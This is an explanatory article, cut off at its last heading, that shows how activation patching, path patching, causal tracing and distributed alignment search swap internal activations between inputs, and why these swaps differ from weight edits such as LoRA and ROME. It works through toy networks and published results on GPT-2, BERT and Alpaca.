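# Interchange interventions and activation patching: why swapping activations between inputs is not a weight change

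## What are activations, weights and an edit to each?

In activation patching, a researcher runs a neural network on one input, overwrites part of its internal state with values the same network computed on another input, and records how the output changes. An interchange intervention is the form of this experiment that tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm, and distributed alignment search is a refinement that swaps only part of the internal state. All three are tools of mechanistic interpretability, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as an attempt to reverse-engineer a model's detailed computations, much as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to readable source code.

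None of these experiments changes the network's weights, the stored numbers that training produced, whereas fine-tuning and several related methods do. Both kinds of edit change the network's output by changing something inside it, so swapping internal states might seem to be a small, temporary change of weights. Deciding whether it is requires fairly exact definitions of a weight and an internal state.

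### One forward pass

A trained network computes an output y = f(x; θ) from its input x and its parameters θ. Each such computation is a forward pass. Training sets θ, which then stays fixed while x changes from run to run.

Most of the arithmetic in a forward pass has the form h = Wx + c, where W is a matrix of weights and c is a vector of biases, usually followed by a nonlinear function. (Papers usually write the bias as b, but here it is c because b also stands for the base input.) "The weights" often loosely means both W and c. The vector h is an activation, or hidden state, which is what the network computes at an internal point for a given input. W and c stay the same for every input, while h generally varies.

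CS 221M's *interventions*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, contains a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two different whole numbers between 0 and 100, x and y, and returns the larger. (If they are equal, it returns their sum.) The first layer computes x − y, y − x, x and y, then applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. For the input (3, 5) this gives 0, 2, 3, 5. The second layer computes y minus 100 times the first value, and x minus 100 times the second, which gives 5 and −197, and ReLU turns these into 5 and 0. The output is their sum, 5. For the input (8, 2), the first layer gives 6, 0, 8, 2, the second gives 0 and 8, and the output is 8. The weights, including the two entries of −100, are identical in both runs, but all the activations differ.

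### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns the token at each position into a vector. A stack of blocks then updates the vector at every position. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write that the stack usually has 12 to 96 or more blocks. After the last block, the model converts the vector at a position into probabilities for the next token.

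Each block has two main parts, an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feedforward layer). Both add their output to the vector that is already there. If hₗ is the vector at some position after block l, then

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ,

where aₗ is the attention output and mₗ the MLP output at that position. This running vector is the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the token's original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added, and as Elhage and colleagues point out, information in the stream persists unless some later layer removes it. An edit at one depth therefore carries forward to all the blocks above. The stream is wide: 512 numbers per position in the original transformer of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and 2,880 in the open-weight models that OpenAI described in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Nor do the individual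 numbers need to mean anything. One could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get the same behaviour.

Attention moves information between positions. In simplified form, its output at position i is a weighted sum of the vectors at positions up to and including i, with coefficients αᵢⱼ that measure how much position j contributes. The model computes these coefficients afresh for every input by comparing a "query" vector at position i with a "key" vector at each position j, so they are activations rather than parameters, although many papers call them "attention weights". The parameters of an attention layer are the matrices that produce the queries, the keys, the vectors to be summed and the final output.

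In a model that processes text from left to right, the activations at a token reflect that token and the tokens before it, but not those after it. Jurafsky and Martin use a pair of sentences in which a chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired, or because it was too wide. A reader links "it" to the chicken in the first and to the road in the second. But the sentences differ only in their last word, so a left-to-right transformer computes identical activations at "it" in both, and its activations differ only at the last word.

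The MLP works on one position at a time. The original transformer's version is

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + c₁)W₂ + c₂,

a linear step up to a wider hidden layer (2,048 numbers against the stream's 512), a ReLU, and a linear step back down. Every position in a layer uses the same W₁, W₂, c₁ and c₂, and each layer has its own set. Newer designs complicate this without disturbing the distinction. In gpt-oss-120b a bank of 128 alternative "expert" networks takes the MLP's place, and a linear router gives each expert a score based on the residual vector. The router's matrix is a parameter. The scores, which vary with the text, are activations.

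Because a layer uses the same weights at every position, changing its W₂ changes its computation at every token of every text. An activation edit can be limited to, for example, the third token of one sentence. The site of an activation edit is the layer, component (attention output, MLP output or residual stream) and token position where it is made. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on finding the right sites, also lets a site consist of selected coordinates or features at a location, and writes the site's value explicitly as a function of the input.

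### Changing a weight and changing an activation

The Stanford network shows the difference. Suppose that during the run on (3, 5) someone overwrites the second hidden value, 2, with 0. The second layer now computes 3 − 0 instead of 3 − 200, both numbers survive the ReLU, and the output is 8. On the next run, without the intervention, the network again returns the larger number. Suppose instead that someone changes the weight that multiplies this hidden value from −100 to 0. The output for (3, 5) is again 8, but the edit stays in place for later inputs in which y is larger, so (2, 7) gives 9. When x is larger, the edit is still there but doesn't change the output, because the hidden value is already zero.

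A static weight edit changes the parameters once, and the change then applies to every input and token. An activation edit changes a vector during a forward pass. The parameters stay the same, and the remaining layers run as usual on the changed vector. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) makes the same distinction between fine-tuning methods, which train modules in weight space, and steering, which adds to or otherwise modifies intermediate activations as the model runs.

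*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used edits to both activations and weights. To find where a language model stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle, the researchers put a saved hidden state into a damaged run, at one layer and token, and checked which states brought back the answer "Seattle". They then rewrote one MLP matrix so that the model would associate the Space Needle with Paris. The inserted state lasted only for that run, while the rewritten matrix processes every later prompt, including those unrelated to Seattle.

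That rewriting method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), is one of four kinds of weight edit often compared with activation edits. The simplest is a bias change, which replaces c with c + Δc and leaves W unchanged. *BitFit* (2021) trained only a language model's biases and its final task classifier, and the biases made up less than 0.1% of the parameters. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) notes that some architectures, including LLaMA, have no biases. In those models, the edit adds a bias vector where there was none.

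A low-rank adapter changes W by adding a matrix of low rank. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes W during training and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes (W + BA)x. The rank r, the number of columns in B, can be very small. In some of the paper's GPT-3 experiments, a rank of one or two was enough, where a full-rank change would have had rank 12,288. Before deployment, one can compute W + BA and store only the sum. The sum is then the layer's new weight matrix, and the model runs no slower than before.

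ROME makes a still narrower change, of rank exactly one. Meng and colleagues treat the MLP's second matrix as a memory that maps "keys" to "values". They take as the key k an average of the vectors that reach this matrix at the end of the subject's name, over a set of texts with varied openings, and they find by optimisation a value v that makes the model give the new answer. The edit sets

W′ = W + uqᵀ, with q = C⁻¹k and u = (v − Wk)/(qᵀk),

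where C summarises how keys are distributed in ordinary text. Multiplying out gives W′k = v, as intended. For any other key k′, the output moves by u times the number qᵀk′, so the edit disturbs an unrelated key only as far as that number differs from zero.

At the other extreme, full fine-tuning lets gradient descent adjust every parameter. Hu and colleagues stress that the change then contains as many numbers as the model has parameters, about 175 billion for GPT-3.

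However large or small, edits like these have a common form. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write an edited linear layer as (W + ΔW)h + (c + Δc), where h is now the vector that enters the layer. Subtracting the original Wh + c leaves the shift in the layer's output,

ΔWh + Δc.

A weight edit applies the same rule, given by ΔW and Δc, to every input, but its effect can differ between inputs. A bias change shifts the layer's output by the same vector each time, but the term ΔWh varies with h, and h varies with the text. Xu and colleagues call the whole family "dynamic weight updates" because they attach multipliers that can scale each edit up or down at run time. For any one setting of the multipliers, the rule is the same for all inputs, and it uses only the h that the current input produces.

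### Base, source and a network that adds

Activation patching uses two inputs, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of these methods, calls the base and the source. The model processes the base input while an intervention fixes some of its internal variables to the values they would have had on the source input. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same names and writes GetVals(model, input, V) for the values that a set of variables V takes on a given input. Here, h(b) is the activation at a fixed site when the network runs on the base input b, and h(s) is the activation at the same site when it runs on the source input s. For example, *Causal Localization*, a Northeastern University course page, pairs the base "The capital of Germany is" with the source "The capital of France is". If the site is the residual stream at the country's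 name in some middle layer, h(b) is the vector the model computes there for "Germany" and h(s) is the one for "France".

In a real language model each of these is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain their method with something much smaller, a network that adds three integers. In their version the inputs are vectors that represent the integers, and it is a hypothesis, to be tested, that the network adds the first two on its way to the answer. For the present purpose it is easier to build that step in. The addition network has inputs x1, x2 and x3, one hidden activation S and one output y:

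S = x1 + x2

y = S + x3

Its weights are the coefficients in these two lines. The weights from x1 and x2 to S are 1, the weight from x3 to S is 0, the weights from S and x3 to y are 1, and both biases are 0. The site is S, so h of an input is the sum of its first two numbers. The base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), the triples that Geiger and colleagues use.

| Input | Hidden sum S | Output y |
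|---|---|---|
| b = (1, 2, 3) | h(b) = 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| s = (4, 5, 6) | h(s) = 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 + 6 = 15 |

Several edits make this network answer 7 on the base input (1, 2, 3), so the output on that input alone can't show which edit was made. Raising the bias on S from 0 to 1 makes every answer too high by one, so (4, 5, 6) gives 16. Raising the x1-to-S weight from 1 to 2 makes S = 2x1 + x2. The base input then gives 4 + 3 = 7, but (4, 5, 6) gives 13 + 6 = 19, because the error equals x1. A third edit leaves the parameters alone and sets S to 4 only while the network runs on (1, 2, 3), so (4, 5, 6) still gives 15.

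A swap sets S to h(s), which depends on an input the network is not processing, whereas a static weight edit is fixed before the network receives either input. Can any single weight change reproduce the effects of swaps for all pairs of inputs? If not, what can we conclude from each kind of edit about how a network computes its answer?

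## How does activation patching insert a value from a second input?

A swap usually takes three forward passes. In the first, the network processes the source input and the experimenter's code saves the activation at the chosen site. In the second, the network processes the base input without intervention to give a baseline output. In the third, the network processes the base input again, but the code replaces the activation the network computes at that site with the saved one. The later layers run as usual, and the experimenter records how the output differs from the baseline.

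In a left-to-right transformer, the inserted vector affects the layers above the site at the same token and, through attention, at later tokens. The layers below the site, and all earlier tokens, keep their activations from the base input. Researchers often run the third pass once for each layer and token position and plot the results as a map.

### The first swap

On the addition network, with S as the site, (4, 5, 6) as the source and (1, 2, 3) as the base, the three passes are:

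1. Source: S = 4 + 5 = 9. The code saves the 9.
2. Base: S = 1 + 2 = 3, so y = 3 + 3 = 6.
3. Base again, with S overwritten: y = 9 + 3 = 12.

Neither input produces 12 by itself, since the base gives 6 and the source gives 15. The 9 comes from the source's first two numbers and the 3 from the base's last. The source's own last number, 6, has no influence at all, because S never contained it. In general the patched output is

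y = (s1 + s2) + b3.

The answer for a given base therefore changes with the source. If the source is (7, 0, 1), the base (1, 2, 3) gives 7 + 3 = 10. If the base is its own source, the swap changes nothing and the answer is 6. If (1, 2, 3) is the source and (4, 5, 6) is the base, the answer is 3 + 6 = 9. The answer also depends on which value is overwritten. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, overwriting y instead of S would copy the source's answer, 15.

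*Causal Abstraction* treats a swap as a "hard intervention", which replaces the rule for a variable with a constant. In the third pass, S = 9 replaces the rule S = x1 + x2. The 9 is the value S takes when the same network runs on the source input, so a different source can give a different constant.

### Mary, John and the logit difference

In a language model the output is a long list of scores rather than one number, so the experimenter also has to choose what to measure. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and then converts the logits into probabilities. A common measure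 for this task is the logit difference,

LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John),

which is positive when the model prefers Mary. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of Mary over John by about 2.7. Across 100,000 such sentences the average difference between the right and wrong names was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

Patching needs a second sentence that changes the answer but little else. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced the second mention of the repeated name with the other name. Here the sentence would end "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer would be "John", so the logit difference, still Mary minus John, turns negative. Zhang and Nanda used the altered sentence as the base and the original as the source, and put the result on a common scale:

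score = (LD patched − LD base) / (LD source − LD base).

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the original preference. For example, if the source's difference is 3.5 and the base's is −3.5, a patch that moves the difference to 0 scores 0.5. When the two sentences give nearly the same difference, the denominator is close to zero and the score is unreliable. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), which patches the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, therefore drops such pairs, leaving 229 of 256 pairs on one task.

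Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Each attention layer in GPT-2 small has 12 heads, which work in parallel and each add a vector to the residual stream. At the end of the sentence, Name Mover heads copy a name to the output, and S-Inhibition heads reduce the Name Mover heads' attention to the repeated name. When Zhang and Nanda patched the S-Inhibition heads' original activations into the run on the altered sentence, the score was 1.04, so these few activations were enough to restore the whole preference.

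The second prompt determines what a swap can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching with "The Louvre is in" finds activations that deal with the landmark, while patching with the Italian version finds those that deal with the language. Patching can't detect an activation that is the same for both prompts, however much the model relies on it. For example, when Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of the repeated name, they detected at most one of the three Name Mover heads, but when they changed the first mention and the other name instead, nearly all their methods found all three.

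Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure a patch's effect by the logit difference, because each component adds its output to the residual stream and so adds a roughly fixed amount to the difference. A head that raises the logits of all names equally leaves the difference unchanged. With probability, adding 2 to a logit may raise the value by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Accuracy is coarser still, because it changes only when a patch changes the answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how language models count characters, also uses logits for its patching scores because they vary more smoothly than probabilities.

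Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads, which Wang and colleagues call Negative Name Movers. In Zhang and Nanda's altered sentences, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so even a very harmful head could lower it by no more than 0.03. One of the two heads scored −0.022, which missed their detection cut-off of about −0.027, although it was detected using the logit difference.

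But the logit difference can mislead too, because the altered sentence makes the model confident in the wrong name. A patch that merely damages the model reduces this confidence and raises the score. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately.

### Clean into corrupted, or corrupted into clean

Most papers call the prompt that produces the behaviour of interest "clean" and the other one "corrupted". Either prompt can supply the inserted activation. Denoising inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the activation it replaces was necessary to maintain the behaviour.

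The two can give opposite results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that depends on two others, A and B, through an AND gate or an OR gate. Let all three be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and patch only A:

| Gate | Denoising A (B stays 0) | Noising A (B stays 1) |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 1 AND 0 = 0: not restored | 0 AND 1 = 0: broken |
| C = A OR B | 1 OR 0 = 1: restored | 0 OR 1 = 1: not broken |

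Denoising misses A in the first circuit, and noising misses it in the second. Real models contain both kinds of structure. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over when the regular Name Movers are disabled, so the two groups act roughly like the inputs to an OR gate. The backup heads usually compensate only partly, so noising still detects the regular heads but understates their importance.

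A successful denoising patch also depends on work done earlier in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising any part of this circuit breaks it, but the neuron's output is the only part that restores the answer when patched by itself. Its clean value already reflects the clean words and the clean head's output, so the patched run doesn't need the earlier steps, but this doesn't show that an ordinary run can do without them.

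Some pairs have no natural clean member. The sentences that end "John gave a drink to" and "Mary gave a drink to" are equally valid, and breaking the answer "Mary" in one is much the same as restoring "John" in the other. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) has this problem with its 160 pairs of prompts about short-term and long-term preferences, which it uses to patch all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B. It treats noising one answer as recovery of the other, and doesn't interpret the two directions as tests of necessity and sufficiency. The choice is easier when the data records which answer people preferred. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score other models' answers), treats the preferred answer as clean and the rejected one as corrupted, and uses noising by default.

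### Path patching: a swap inside a swap

An ordinary swap affects everything downstream of the site. Path patching restricts the effect to one route, for instance from one attention head to another. It needs a second swap, which is easiest to see if the addition network gets one more hidden activation, T:

S = x1 + x2

T = S × x3

y = S + T

S now affects the output both directly and through T. The base (1, 2, 3) gives S = 3, T = 9 and y = 12, and the source (4, 5, 6) gives S = 9, T = 54 and y = 63. An ordinary swap at S gives S = 9, T = 9 × 3 = 27 and y = 36, and this mixes the two routes. To patch only the route through T:

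1. Run the base with S set to 9, and save the resulting T, which is 27.
2. Run the base again with S left at 3, but set T to 27. The output is 3 + 27 = 30.

T takes the inserted value, 27, only in a run that already contains a swap, not on either input alone, so *Causal Abstraction* classes path patching as a recursive interchange intervention. Patching only the direct route would give 9 + 9 = 18. Compared with the unpatched 12, the route through T adds 18 and the direct route adds 6. These add up to exactly the full swap's increase of 24 because y is the sum of S and T.

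Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find their 26 heads. For each sentence about Mary and John, they used a source sentence with the same wording but three unrelated names. They first patched the direct path from each head to the output, which could run through MLPs but not through other attention heads. Patching a few heads in the last layers, the Name Movers, greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching two others, the Negative Name Movers, greatly increased it. They then worked backwards, patching the paths from earlier heads into the Name Movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends, and found the four S-Inhibition heads.

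This also distinguishes circuits that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, a component influences the output only through a second component. In the other, the first component acts on the output directly, while the second takes its signal as input and boosts or cancels it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that only the second circuit has a direct path from the first component to the output that can be patched.

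### Where the inserted value comes from

Many experiments called activation patching use no second input. Zero ablation overwrites an activation with zeros, and mean ablation overwrites it with its average over a set of inputs, so both use the same replacement value on every run. On the addition network with base (1, 2, 3), zero ablation at S gives 0 + 3 = 3. If the reference set for the mean is (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), the average S is 6 and mean ablation gives 6 + 3 = 9.

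| Edit | Inserted value | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention | h(s) | the source, which can change with every run |
| Mean ablation | average of h over a reference set | nothing, once the set is fixed |
| Zero ablation | 0 | nothing |
| Added noise | h(b) plus a random vector | the base and a random draw |
| Patching between models | h(b) as another model computes it | the base and the other model's weights |

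Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average activation as something like a bias term, so they used means instead. A mean removes what varies across the reference set, such as which name a head outputs, but keeps what is constant, such as that it outputs a name at all. They averaged over sentences with three different names because the original sentences all repeat a name, and a mean over those would have preserved this clue. They computed a separate mean for each sentence template, so the inserted value is constant only within a template.

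In patching between models, the second run differs in its weights rather than its input. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) runs the same text through a language model before and after preference tuning, and replaces one layer's hidden states in one version with those from the other. The paper calls the model that supplies the activations the "source". The inserted states differ from the originals only because tuning changed the weights, so the experiment measures that weight change's effect at one layer.

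The many variants have led to inconsistent naming. Zhang and Nanda, like Heimersheim and Nanda, list "activation patching", "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" as names for one technique. Heimersheim and Nanda also call the base the "destination". The 2025 *Journal of Machine Learning Research* version of *Causal Abstraction* proposes using "activation patch" for any intervention on a network's hidden vectors and "interchange intervention" only for fixing variables to the values they take on another input. Under these definitions, zero ablation is an activation patch but not an interchange intervention. The narrower term also covers swaps in small causal models that aren't neural networks. Swapping selected directions in an activation is called a distributed interchange intervention.

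### From mediation analysis to causal tracing

Two lines of work introduced activation swaps to language-model research in 2020. In one, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) borrowed mediation analysis, a method used in fields such as medicine and meant to separate a cause's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate step. For example, a drug may act on an illness directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect. The paper treated neurons and attention heads as intermediate steps, like the aspirin in this example.

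Their main example was gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the text and set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". This swap, with "nurse" as the base and "man" as the source, measures the neuron's indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, they changed the text to "man" and kept the neuron at its "nurse" value.

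In the same month, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used interventions to test whether BERT, a language model from Google, combines negation with relations between word meanings as a simple algorithm would (*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*). On parts of their dataset, BERT's causal behaviour matched the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues turned this into a general method in the 2021 paper with the three-number addition example.

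In 2022, Meng and colleagues searched for stored facts with a method they called causal tracing. It produces the corrupted run by adding random Gaussian noise to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of the subject's tokens, such as those of "Space Needle". The inserted value comes from a run of the same prompt without the noise, so the method doesn't need a second prompt.

Zhang and Nanda tested whether this choice affects the results by comparing noise with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings, and for the replacements they built a set of 145 prompt pairs. They patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL at the subject's last token, five adjacent layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but this peak was barely visible with replaced subjects.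 Across window sizes, the noise peak was two to five times higher. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacement gave the sharper peak.

They suspected that noise puts the model in states that never occurred in training, and results on the Mary and John sentences gave some support for this. On clean prompts, the Name Movers gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise, the two names received nearly equal shares, 0.26 and 0.21. Inserting the clean S-Inhibition activations then gave a score of only 0.49, compared with 1.04 when the corrupted run used a replaced name. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the method is sensitive to the noise level, since with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right answer.

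The metric and the number of layers patched together also affected where facts appeared to be located in GPT-2 XL. With replaced subjects, effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times as large as those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. In the original setting, which used noise and probability, patching three, five and ten layers together produced peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. Zhang and Nanda recommended replacing tokens, using the logit difference and patching single layers first. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters, and they tested only denoising.

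More recent papers mostly refine this advice. *LLMs are Bayesian* keeps the normalised logit difference but adds controls that insert random vectors of the same length as the real ones, since almost any large disturbance might change the output somewhat. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a paper on how models recover from corrupted inputs, measures the change in the correct token's logit and patches corrupted and uncorrupted positions separately. It also blends the clean and corrupted activations in varying proportions to show how the effect grows from no swap to a full one.

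## How does distributed alignment search swap only part of a hidden state?

In the addition network, one hidden activation, S, holds only the sum of the first two inputs, so swapping it transfers only that sum. Trained networks rarely separate quantities this cleanly. One neuron (a single coordinate of an activation) can help represent several quantities, and one quantity can depend on many neurons, so swapping whole neurons may transfer too much or too little. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns which directions of the activation to swap, and these need not line up with individual neurons.

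### The rotated addition network

Two neurons are enough to show the problem. Let S = x1 + x2 as before, but suppose that no neuron holds S by itself:

h1 = (S + x3)/√2

h2 = (S − x3)/√2

y = √2 · h1

Since √2 · h1 = S + x3, this network gives the same answer as the original on every input. (Strictly, the change of coordinates from S and x3 to h1 and h2 is a reflection, but "rotation" is the usual loose term for any change that preserves lengths and angles.)

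| Input | S | x3 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 6/√2 ≈ 4.24 | 0 | 6 |
| s = (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 6 | 15/√2 ≈ 10.61 | 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 | 15 |

Swapping the sum should give 9 + 3 = 12. But swapping h1 gives 15, because h1 also contains the source's x3. Swapping h2 leaves the answer at 6, because the output doesn't use h2, and swapping both gives 15 again. A researcher who swapped only whole neurons would wrongly conclude that the network has no separate representation of x1 + x2.

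The sum lies along the direction r = (1, 1)/√2. Multiplying the activation by r gives (h1 + h2)/√2 = S, which is 3 on the base and 9 on the source. To swap along r, one adds the difference, 6, to the base activation in that direction:

(6/√2, 0) + 6 · (1, 1)/√2 = (12/√2, 6/√2).

The output is now √2 · 12/√2 = 12, the correct value. The component along the perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, carries x3 and keeps its base value. The result is the activation the network would compute on an input such as (4, 5, 3).

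For any number of directions, the swap replaces h(b) with

h′ = h(b) + Rᵀ(R h(s) − R h(b)).

Here R is a matrix with one row per swapped direction. Its rows are orthonormal, so each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. R h(b) and R h(s) are the coordinates of the two activations along those directions, and Rᵀ turns their difference into a change to the full activation. The part of the activation perpendicular to the rows stays as it was in the base run. If the rows are the axes of individual neurons, this is an ordinary neuron swap. If there are as many rows as neurons, the swap replaces the whole activation, so h′ = h(s). Two matrices whose rows span the same subspace make the same swap, because R affects the result only through the product RᵀR.

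Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced this operation as the distributed interchange intervention in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. In their small example, a network computes the logical AND of two inputs, using weights that rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. An output above zero counts as "true", and the network is correct on all four possible inputs. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first input's value should turn "false" into "true". Swapping the first neuron gives −0.26, which is still false, but swapping the first coordinate after undoing the rotation gives 0.08, which is true.

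### Learning which directions to swap

In a trained model, nobody knows R in advance. The researcher begins with a high-level model, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third", and chooses a site and a number of directions. Gradient descent then learns R by repeating these steps:

1. Sample a base and a source, and make the swap in the high-level model to get a target output. For (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), the target is 12.
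2. Make the matching swap in the network, replacing h(b) with h′.
3. Compute the cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the network gives the target output a low probability.
4. Adjust R to reduce this loss, keeping its rows orthonormal.

In symbols, the search minimises

L(R) = Σ −log p(target for b and s | base b, with h(b) replaced by h′),

where the sum runs over the sampled pairs. If the high-level model has several variables, each gets its own set of directions, perpendicular to the rest, and a single swap can take values from several sources at once.

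Identifying the right direction takes more than one pair of inputs. In the rotated network, swapping along either (1, 1)/√2 or (2, −1)/√5 changes the answer on (1, 2, 3) to the correct 12 when the source is (4, 5, 6). When the source is (7, 0, 1), the correct answer is 10, but swapping along (2, −1)/√5 gives 5.2. Swapping along (1, 1)/√2 gives the correct answer for every pair.

Training changes only R, and the network's weights stay frozen. R is also fixed after training, so all later swaps use the same directions, but the value inserted along them still comes from the source. In the rotated network, that value is 9 for the source (4, 5, 6) and 7 for (7, 0, 1), with the same R and weights.

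### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small three-layer network that compares two pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Each object was a random vector, and the network answered perfectly even on vectors it had not seen in training.

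An alignment's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network and the high-level model give the same output. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for the two equality checks, compared with 0.60 for the best alignment from a brute-force search over groups of neurons. Converting the learned rotation into the nearest alignment with whole neurons gave 0.73. DAS reached at most 0.67 in the second layer and was close to chance (0.50) in the third. An alternative high-level model that stored the identity of the first object stayed near chance in every layer.

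These comparisons somewhat favour DAS. The scores are the best of three runs and come from the data used to learn the rotation, while the brute-force search tried only groups of neighbouring neurons because there are too many possible groups to try them all. But the gap is wide, and the algorithm that fitted was the expected one.

The second experiment used a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ in a single word. A man talking to someone in a taxi is talking to someone in a car, but "not" reverses the direction of such inferences. In layer 9, DAS found separate subspaces for the presence of "not" and for the relation between the two words, with an IIA of 1.00. The nearest alignment with whole neurons had an IIA of 0.51. The paper also gives brute-force results for this task, but all nine figures are identical to those for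 the equality task, which suggests a copying error.

Geiger and colleagues then learned a second rotation inside each subspace to test whether it could be split into simpler parts. In the equality network, they could not recover the first object's identity from the subspace for "these two match" (IIA about 0.5). In BERT, the subspace for the relation between the words split almost perfectly into one part for each word (IIA 0.97 to 0.98). A perfect IIA for the whole subspace had not revealed that it held the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation, rather than the relation itself.

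DAS couldn't raise the IIA above chance on untrained networks with random weights and small hidden layers, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. A large enough network seems to contain some directions that happen to steer the output in the desired way.

### Alpaca and the learned boundary

In DAS, the researcher chooses how many directions to swap. Trying every option for an activation of 1,024 numbers would take 1,024 separate training runs. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) replaced this search with Boundless DAS, which learns the number of directions together with the rotation.

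Boundless DAS rotates the whole activation and gives the i-th rotated coordinate a weight

mᵢ = σ((i − l)/β) · σ((u − i)/β),

where l and u are learned lower and upper boundaries and σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Coordinates well inside the boundaries have weights near 1 and take the source's value. Those well outside have weights near 0 and keep the base's value, and those near a boundary get a mixture. During training the researcher gradually lowers β, which sharpens the boundaries, and before testing rounds every weight to 0 or 1.

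Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They told it to say yes if an amount lay between two prices and no otherwise, which it did correctly 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms that would solve the task:

| High-level variable | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation, about |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | 0.50 |
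| Whether it is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the two prices | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The price range as a single unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two checks against the price limits clearly fit best. They appeared shortly after the amount around layer 10, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5–10% of the activation's dimensions.

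If a fixed rotation corresponds to something the model uses, it should keep working when details of the prompt change. Wu and colleagues learned one on prompts with the range $5.49 to $8.49 and applied it unchanged to the range $2.51 to $5.51. The highest IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. In separate tests of the two-check algorithm, the highest IIA was 0.83 both when they added irrelevant text to the prompt and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

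The transfer tests were also a useful control. In a model of the same design with random weights, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 0.69, slightly above the 0.66 from always guessing the more common answer, but its IIA fell to zero on the transfer tests. A failed search is harder to interpret, since Boundless DAS may miss a variable that the network represents non-linearly, or the researchers may not have thought of the algorithm the network uses.

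### Finding the site

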